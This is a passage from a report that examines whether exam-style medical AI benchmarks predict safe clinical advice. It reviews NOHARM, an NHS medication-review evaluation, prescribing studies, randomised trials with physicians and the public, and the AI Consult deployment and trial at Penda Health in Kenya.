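Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 physicians in general practice or hospital medicine. Each wrote plans for six NOHARM cases, two with conventional resources only, two with access to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The team scored the resulting 606 plans, 202 per condition, against the same expert ratings it had used for the models' plans.

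Wu and colleagues report that AI assistance reduced the potential harm in the physicians' plans. To keep the comparison fair, the main analysis groups physicians by the condition they were assigned, whether or not they used the assistant. Only 72 of the 101 physicians exchanged messages with it, so the analysis may understate how much the assistant can help those who consult it.

The physicians who did use the assistant sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and sending more was not associated with better plans. They left out some appropriate actions that the assistant had suggested, but thought of others that it had missed. If they had added all of its recommendations to their plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than the assistant alone.

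The same physicians worked under all three conditions, so what they learned from the assistant in one case could have affected their plans for later cases without it. The team varied the order to limit this. The cases were written descriptions, so the study measured the quality of plans, not patient outcomes.

### Do exam scores predict safe advice?

The 2025 version of NOHARM compared 31 models' results with their scores on five other benchmarks. PubMedQA was not one of them, but MedQA was. That version used three measures:

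- *Safety* is the severity-weighted avoidance of harm.
- *Completeness* is the share of cases in which the plan included every action whose omission could cause moderate or severe harm.
- *Restraint* is the share of recommendations that were clearly appropriate, as opposed to uncertain.

Safety had a correlation of 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.64 with LMArena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer. Each benchmark accounts for about 40% of the variation in safety. MedQA scores correlated significantly only with Restraint (0.51), and none of the five benchmarks predicted Completeness.

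This partly supports the general-ability argument, since stronger models tended to be safer. But a science test and a popularity ranking predicted safety better than a medical exam did.

Completeness matters more because omissions cause most of the severe errors. Of the 31 models, OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest Restraint score, at 69.3%, and the lowest Completeness score, at 28.2%. It rarely recommended anything doubtful, but it left out something important in nearly three-quarters of cases. It had done very well on the original licensing questions in the experiment by Bedi and colleagues.

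Adding PubMedQA to this comparison would take little work, because the NOHARM scores are public and many of the models are still available. A strong correlation between PubMedQA scores and Completeness would be surprising, and would be the best evidence yet for PubMedQA as a proxy.

### Medication reviews in the NHS

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) looked only at drugs, whereas NOHARM covers all kinds of medical management. The team gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b the coded health records of patients in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England, and asked it to find medication problems that needed action. An expert clinician judged its answers for 277 patients, whom the team chose to include many complicated cases.

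The clinician found problems in 206 of the 277 patients, and the model had flagged all of them. It correctly cleared 59 of the 71 patients without problems. Its accuracy on the question "Does this patient have a medication problem?" was therefore 95.7%.

The more detailed results are much worse. The model identified every problem without error in 121 of the 206 patients, and proposed a fully appropriate remedy for 71 of those. Counting the 59 patients it rightly left alone, its output was completely correct for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%). Among patients who had a problem, it was completely correct for 34%. The model was good at noticing that something was wrong but much less good at deciding what to do, and a closed question about these patients would not have shown most of this difference.

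Normand and colleagues sorted the failures by cause. They counted 178 failures in 148 patients:

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too confident despite missing information | 51 | Advised withholding methotrexate because of an interaction with a painkiller, without asking a specialist, though a serious illness could have relapsed |
| Applied a guideline without adjusting it to the patient | 49 | Advised restarting four heart drugs that a frail 80-year-old had stopped nine months earlier |
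| Misunderstood how care works in the UK | 30 | Treated two strengths of ramipril as a duplicate, when the patient needed both to make up a 3.75 mg dose |
| Got a fact wrong | 25 | Confused a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, a heart drug, with one containing clopidogrel, which prevents clots |
| Chose the right goal but unsafe steps | 23 | Advised stopping a contraceptive pill before arranging a replacement |

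They class only the 25 factual errors (14%) as failures of knowledge and the other 86% as failures to reason about context. Some of that 86% could also reflect missing knowledge. Eleven of the failures about UK care came from not knowing how the health service operates. Nine of the "too confident" failures were missed safety concerns, such as a patient taking methotrexate without the folic acid that should go with it, and a model could miss these through ignorance. Counting all 20 as failures of knowledge raises that share to 25%, which still leaves three-quarters of the failures as misreadings of the patient's situation.

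Some of that misreading was due to the set-up. The records contained no free-text notes, so the model often couldn't have known why a doctor had chosen a treatment or what a frail patient wanted. The model also had to recommend specific actions, such as "Stop diltiazem", and could refer a patient to a specialist only if it stated what needed to happen. Such requirements will sometimes lead a model to act too soon. But the model also mistook combinations of two prescriptions for errors, even though the instructions explained that doctors often combine them to reach a dose.

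The perfect detection rate is somewhat suspect because the clinician saw the model's answers while reviewing each patient, which makes it easier to agree with them. When the team reran the model on patients it had flagged, it flagged them again only 96.4% of the time. Of the patients it had cleared, it flagged 37% on a later run. Normand and colleagues calculate that a model this inconsistent should have had an accuracy of about 88%, so seeing its answers probably swayed the clinician enough to raise the measured accuracy by at least 8 points.

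Performance was also worse for patients who took more drugs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.83 for patients on up to four drugs and 0.65 for those on 15 or more. Medical training did not make up for a weaker general model. On an automated version of the score, MedGemma 27B got 0.24, slightly more than the general model it was built from (0.20) but about half as much as gpt-oss-120b (0.46).

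None of the five causes in the table would show up in a PubMedQA score. Four of them can occur only when there is a patient, and the fifth, getting a fact wrong, is less likely when the abstract supplies the facts.

### Prescribing errors, doses and interactions

In a study from Singapore, *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) planted 91 errors in 40 invented patient charts from 16 specialties. Six pharmacists checked the prescriptions with and without help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. They caught 46% of the errors on their own and 61% with the model, but the differences between the set-ups were not statistically significant. Of the errors that could cause serious harm, the model alone caught 52% and pharmacists with the model caught 66%.

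The model's help raised accuracy for every type of error except dosing errors, where accuracy fell from 52% to 43%. Ong and colleagues suggest this happened because the model lacked knowledge. Recommended doses vary between regions and hospitals, and the model had learned from general text, not current dosing guidelines. If so, the pharmacists may have trusted the model over their own better judgment.

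Giving the models reference material improved the others in the study, but Claude's accuracy went from 51% to 49%, a difference of about two errors. Missing knowledge was therefore probably not the only problem, at least for Claude, the best model.

PubMedQA mostly leaves out dosing, so these pharmacists could not have known from a high score that the model's help could make their dosing checks worse.

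A model's score on a drug interaction test depends heavily on the reference used. Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, used a commercial interaction checker as the standard for intensive care patients. Ong and colleagues report that doctors override as many as 95% of the alerts from conventional prescribing software, often because the alerts are irrelevant to the patient. A model that sensibly ignored a trivial interaction would lose marks against a checker that lists everything, but an expert reviewer could give it credit.

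*RxBench*, a Chinese test of prescription review, shows how much the answer format can change the results. In *Human-Level and Beyond*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on questions from pharmacists' training textbooks and gave 100 of the questions to 27 hospital pharmacists. Some questions offered five options. Others required the test-taker to read a patient's details and prescription, name the type of error and propose a correction.

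| | Single choice (accuracy) | Short answer (score from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Best model on each format | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| Most senior pharmacists | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Junior pharmacists | 0.83 | 0.25 |

Much of the fall from 0.94 to 0.43 must come from the marking, because the pharmacists' scores fell just as far. A short answer got zero if it named the wrong type of error, even if the proposed correction was sensible. The fall therefore doesn't prove that models can recognise good answers but can't produce them. The best models still did better than the pharmacists on both formats, though the pharmacists worked without the reference books they would normally consult.

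The RxBench results don't separate missing knowledge from misreading. A mid-ranking model's short-answer score rose by nearly 30% after further training on about 2,500 similar cases, from which it may have learned either pharmacology or how these textbooks classify errors.

In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, seven critical care clinicians reviewed drug plans that four models had written for eight intensive care patients. Depending on the model, 16% to 57% of the plans contained a life-threatening recommendation. The best of these models was the original GPT-4, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. Still, comparing them with the NHS review, which found only one failure among 178 that could have caused severe harm, shows how much the danger depends on the setting.

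### How far to trust the ratings

Expert ratings are a better guide to safety than an answer key, but experts disagree. In NOHARM, the three raters agreed on 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate options, but ratings counted as agreeing if they fell within three neighbouring points, such as 7, 8 and 9. One expert could expect mild harm from leaving out a test and another severe harm, and they would still count as agreeing. Since a severe rating has to be unanimous, the benchmark probably misses some errors that most specialists would call severe.

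The team also dropped any case that a specialist rejected, and chose the final 100 from 149 candidates. PubMedQA's annotators similarly discarded items they couldn't settle. Both benchmarks therefore contain fewer of the disputed cases in which a doctor most needs a second opinion. The NHS study had only one reviewer, so nobody can tell how often a colleague would have judged the same advice differently.

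A hundred cases are also too few to measure rare events precisely. A severe-error rate of about 3% means three cases, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 8% if the cases are independent. The variants add many more answers, but they are based on the same patients, so they add little information about other patients. All the cases come from a single health system and involve non-emergency questions that puzzled a primary care doctor.

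The rates also depend on the scoring rules. Doing nothing led to a severe error in about 29% of cases in the 2025 version of NOHARM and 37% in the 2026 version, which has the same number of cases and ratings. Changes in the scoring presumably caused the difference, so comparisons between models within one version are more reliable than any single percentage.

Finally, all of these studies assessed potential harm. In the NHS study, a clinician judged what would happen if somebody followed the model's advice without checking it, and expected no harm or only mild harm from 92% of the failures. No patient received the advice. A doctor who received it might have spotted the duplicate ramipril "error" at once, or might have been too busy to notice that a frail woman was restarting four drugs.

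## Trials and deployments with clinicians and patients

A PubMedQA score measures how a model performs on its own, but a patient's care depends on what people do with the model's answers. In one trial, models that did well alone did not measurably help members of the public. In Kenyan clinics, an assistant built on one of the same models reduced clinicians' errors. The results probably differed largely because of who used the model and how the software presented its advice, neither of which a benchmark score measures.

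### Members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios to handle as if they had come up at home. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

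The team randomly assigned participants to use one of three models or to join a control group. The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
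| Model mentions one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User lists one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the groups that used a model. Its odds of naming relevant conditions were 1.76 times as high as theirs, which implies a success rate between 40% and 50%.

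Information was lost in both directions between users and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 users had left important details out of their first message. Only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions users finally listed, 39% were relevant, so users were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. Similar messages could also lead to opposite advice. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in nearly the same words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

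Bean and colleagues then checked whether a benchmark would have predicted these results. For each scenario, they compared each model's accuracy on MedQA questions about the same conditions with its users' results, using 236 questions in total. The two were largely uncorrelated, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. Each scenario had only about 24 questions, so the benchmark scores were imprecise, which would weaken any correlation. Even so, a hospital could not have used these scores to find the scenarios in which users would go wrong.

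Simulated patients did not predict the human users' results much better. When a second model played the patient, it chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for human users. Across scenarios, the simulated and human results were weakly related for the course of action and unrelated for the conditions.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and someone with a real headache might describe it differently. But the main failure, users leaving out important information, can't occur in PubMedQA, because each item comes with a relevant abstract that lacks only its conclusion. PubMedQA also doesn't require anyone to act on the answer.

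### Clinicians with an assistant

The first trials with clinicians were disappointing, even though clinicians know which symptoms matter and so should be better placed to use a model. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on medical second opinions from models, summarises two trials by Goh and colleagues. In the first, from 2024, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the second, from 2025, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

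Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused the case descriptions and scoring scheme of the 2024 trial but changed how physicians worked with GPT-4. They instructed the model to analyse the case, compare its diagnoses with the clinician's, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and briefly critique each diagnosis. They randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see the model's analysis either before or after giving their own.

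Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% when the model gave its assessment before theirs and 82% when it gave it afterward. The model alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either assisted group. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the 2024 trial to the workflow, because the model alone had a similar median score in both trials (92% in the 2024 trial and 89.5% in this one). If they are right, a benchmark score for GPT-4 would have been equally high before both trials, although the first found no significant benefit and the second found a gain of 7 to 10 points.

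The comparison between the trials is suggestive but not conclusive. The trials had different physicians, and most of those in the later one used generative AI at least monthly, so practice could explain part of the gain. The 75% also comes from the first answers of the group that saw the model's analysis second. Those physicians had another chance to think about each case, which might have raised their scores a little even without a model.

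The order of answering had an unexpected effect on the model. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician answered first, but only 3% of the time when the model did. A second opinion is less useful if it is biased towards the first, and a benchmark that tests a model without showing it anyone else's answer would not detect this bias.

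Pooled results suggest that LLM assistance usually improves physicians' diagnostic accuracy a little. Feuerriegel's meta-analysis, *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, covers 15 studies with 498 physicians and finds an overall Hedges' g of 0.20 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.29). Hedges' g is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, so the average physician with a model would score higher than about 58% of physicians without one.

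Another meta-analysis, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found better documentation but factual error rates of about 26% to 36%. It found no overall time savings, although individual products can differ. MedPage Today (2026) reports a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a model that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis. Physicians who used it on rheumatology cases were faster but no more accurate.

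### When the advice is wrong

Physicians' scores can improve on average even when some physicians give up a correct answer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the second-opinion group's scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested over-reliance directly. Its 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. All could consult GPT-4o's recommendations on six case descriptions. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

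Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice in half of their cases. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The loss on the cases with flawed advice was probably about twice as large, since the other half had sound advice. Using the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of physicians did.

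The trial had no group without a model, so part of the difference between the groups is the benefit of good advice that the second group did not receive. The trial can't show how much worse flawed advice is than none. After 20 hours of training, the model's errors still affected physicians' performance.

Citations may not solve this problem, even though a physician can check the source. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone. They then saw the answer and sources from CORA, a search-based assistant, judged whether the sources supported its answer, and could change their own.

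Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Whether they changed their minds depended heavily on the citations:

| Situation | No citation seemed to support CORA | A citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopts CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician keeps own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

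The second row has only 48 decisions, and the physicians themselves judged the citations. Physicians CORA had already persuaded may have been more willing to see support in its sources, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. The pattern is still worrying because showing sources is a standard way to make a medical assistant safer.

PubMedQA comes closest to a real clinical risk when it tests whether a model misreads an abstract, because a model that does so may cite the abstract for a claim it doesn't support. But a wrong answer can also have a citation that supports it. For example, an assistant could wrongly recommend starting a statin before bypass surgery and cite the 2011 study by Sakamoto and colleagues. A physician who checked the study would find the result the assistant described.

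The study also gives a rough idea of how much a model's accuracy matters once a physician is involved. Across all cases, physicians adopted correct advice 64.3% of the time when they had been wrong, and kept a right answer 64.6% of the time when CORA was wrong. Suppose these habits stay the same, and a model is right with probability *a*, regardless of whether the physician is. The physician's final accuracy is then:

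0.708 × [*a* + 0.646(1 − *a*)] + 0.292 × 0.643*a* ≈ 0.46 + 0.44*a*

On these assumptions, a model has to be right about 57% of the time on the clinical task before it helps the physician at all, and each further 10 points of accuracy add about 4 points to the physician's. A two-point lead of one model over another would therefore add less than one point to the physician's accuracy, even if PubMedQA measured accuracy on that task perfectly.

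CORA was right in about 87.5% of the decisions, going by the published counts, so the physicians would have done better by always accepting its answer. Physicians in the NOHARM study also left out appropriate actions that their assistant had suggested. Physicians can therefore lose accuracy by trusting a model too little as well as too much.

### An assistant in Kenyan clinics

All of these studies used written cases. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested an assistant called AI Consult with real patients. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship. AI Consult uses GPT-4o to check the clinicians' notes during each visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red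 alert but can ignore its advice.

One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch a possible heart defect in an infant whose heart made a whooshing sound. She said she would otherwise have missed it. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits for errors. The error rates below follow from the published reductions and numbers needed to treat:

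| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction | Reduction in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | about 28% | about 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Ordering tests | about 35% | about 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | about 35% | about 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Treatment | about 57% | about 49% | 13% | 4% |

The first three columns of figures cover March and April, after an introductory month. Avoiding one treatment error in every 14 visits is a substantial benefit for a tool that runs in the background, but treatment errors still occurred in about half of visits. The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error (kappa of 0.22 to 0.29) and judged only the written record. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write longer notes, which could make the same care look better.

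The last column is the most relevant to benchmark scores. Penda used GPT-4o throughout, yet the reduction in treatment errors tripled after the first month. Chance could explain some of that, because the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap. The alerts are firmer evidence that the effect grew. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, although only one group could see the alerts. By the end, the share had fallen to 20% for clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% for the others.

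Penda's engineers had fixed delays so that advice arrived in under three seconds on average, and adjusted the alerts so that they no longer recommended tests the clinics couldn't perform. Managers then appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and showed them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. Clinicians had to click a button to open an earlier version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits.

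Penda also considered speed when choosing a model. It accepted that longer reasoning improves answers to difficult questions, but found that slow advice arrived after the clinician had already explained the plan to the patient. A buyer who ranked models by benchmark accuracy could have chosen a more accurate model that was less useful because it responded too slowly.

OpenAI calls the difference between what models can do and how people use them a "model-implementation gap". The company funded the study, took part in the analysis, and employs several of the paper's authors, so it had an interest in showing that good implementation closes the gap.

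Patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Patients' reports can also make bad prescribing look better. Patients who received an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%).

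Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study. In one, AI Consult failed to suggest a safer alternative to a drug that a patient in early pregnancy should not have taken. In another, it detected an unsafe prescription for a newborn, but the clinician was in the group that could not see its alerts. Two patients died. AI Consult had raised red alerts in both cases, but it did not show them to the clinician in one, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them in the other. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm, but 12 reports are too few to rule out rare harms.

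### The randomised trial that followed

A separate trial at Penda began four days after that rollout ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, an inappropriate prescription or death. *Nature Medicine* published the results in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

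Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, which favours the tool, with a 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.08. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group. Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

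Under PubMedQA's rules, the answer to "Does AI Consult reduce treatment failure?" would be "no". More accurately, a large benefit is unlikely and a small one is possible. The team designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic because many primary care patients recover anyway. Some control clinicians may also have learned from the tool during the earlier rollout, which would have made the groups more alike.

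Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits gave better ratings to the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. These are the gains in the title of NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). The figures on individual prescribing decisions were less encouraging:

- Correct use of antibiotics for fever did not differ detectably between the groups (odds ratio 0.86, interval 0.48 to 1.55).
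- Among patients who did need an antibiotic, reviewers found a poor or unsafe prescription for 5 of 29 in the AI group and 14 of 48 in the control group, too few to establish a difference.
- The estimate for incorrect malaria prescriptions was so imprecise (0.17 to 3.43) that it reveals almost nothing.
- Spending on antibiotics was 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, while running the model cost 4 cents.

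A panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged 91.8% of them safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel considered their response unjustified 71.6% of the time. A more accurate model could have improved at most the small share of bad alerts, but clinicians did not fully follow most of the good ones. Unlike the earlier study, this trial offered no incentives to use the tool.

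The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance for developing the tool, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

### The study that would test PubMedQA

None of these trials can show whether a model with a higher PubMedQA score would have helped more. Most tested only one model. The trial by Bean and colleagues tested three but used MedQA for its comparison.

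A direct test would put several models with different PubMedQA scores into the same assistant, with the same instructions, alerts and staff training. Researchers would randomly assign clinicians to one of the models or to none, and choose the outcomes in advance. Treatment errors would be a practical main outcome because they are common, and harmful prescriptions and treatment failure would be secondary outcomes. Clinicians and raters should not know which model is in use.

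Such a study would be large but not impossible. Suppose one model leads to treatment errors in 49% of visits and another in 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, raters would need to review about 2,400 visits per model, or about 3,700 after allowing for differences between clinicians as Agweyu and colleagues did. At the larger size, four models and a control group would require more than 18,000 reviewed visits, about three times as many as Korom and colleagues had.

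The number of models is a harder limit. With five models, a single swap between neighbours in the ranking would make the rank correlation statistically non-significant. Penda's software could allow a cheaper first stage, because it has a "shadow mode" that records alerts without showing them. Researchers could run twenty models silently on the same visits and check whether those with higher PubMedQA scores detect more of the errors that physicians find. Korom and colleagues made a similar check for GPT-4o. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment alert and 34% of those that ended with a green one. For the choice of tests, however, error rates did not differ detectably by alert colour.

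Shadow mode can't show how clinicians would respond, so a randomised trial of a few models would still have to follow. Google's two MedGemma models would be an interesting pair to compare, since the newer one scored higher on MedQA and lower on PubMedQA. If clinicians made fewer errors with the older model, that would be evidence that PubMedQA measures something useful that MedQA misses.

### What regulators and journals ask for

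The FDA leaves decision support software unregulated if it meets four conditions, none of which involves a benchmark score. Regulators elsewhere can use different criteria. Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so ethics committees and an independent safety board provided the safeguards in the trial. The trial of Prof. Valmed shows that regulatory clearance is not evidence of better decisions.

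Medical journals increasingly expect trials of AI to follow reporting standards. Agweyu and colleagues used CONSORT-AI, an extension of the usual standard for randomised trials, and reported the release of GPT-4o they tested, its settings and its full instructions, because a different release or different instructions could produce different results. Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers register trials in advance, run them at several centres within ordinary clinical work, and use shared outcome measures that prioritise safety and errors.

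Researchers also want benchmarks to change. Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, a perspective article that *PLOS Medicine* published in July, are concerned with agents, systems that gather information and take several steps on their own. They argue that comparing a final answer with a key is not enough for such systems, and propose three further measures:

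- *Action appropriateness* is whether the system takes sensible actions at the right point in the patient's care.
- *Process safety* is whether it avoids dangerous steps, such as recommending a treatment without checking for contraindications.
- *Resource stewardship* is whether it avoids unnecessary tests, procedures, referrals and costs.

An agent version of the statin question could start with a patient due for bypass surgery. The system would lose marks for recommending a new statin without checking kidney function, even if it had summarised the 2011 paper perfectly. Since good doctors may handle the same patient differently, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues want expert panels to define an acceptable range of care instead of one correct path. They acknowledge that this would be expensive, and that developers could still train systems to score well without making them more useful.

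*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026) tested 16 systems on 750 real patient cases, checking how they reached their answers as well as the answers themselves. All 16 committed to an answer more often than the evidence allowed. For some, up to one in five correct verdicts relied on an investigation that the case writers had prohibited. Grading like PubMedQA's would have given those verdicts full marks.

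Papers agree less on how much weight to give patient outcomes. *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning* proposes judging a system's reasoning alongside outcomes and the reference answer. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* goes further and treats outcomes only as confirmation. It does not count a lack of short-term benefit to patients as failure if the process of care has improved.

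The Penda trial partly supports that position. According to its investigators, detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients, and few health systems could run such a trial for every new model. But if better process scores always counted in a tool's favour and disappointing outcomes never counted against it, no result could show that the tool doesn't work. AI Consult improved the ratings of treatment plans without detectably changing whether patients with a fever received the right antibiotic, and a hospital that measured only the ratings would have missed this discrepancy.
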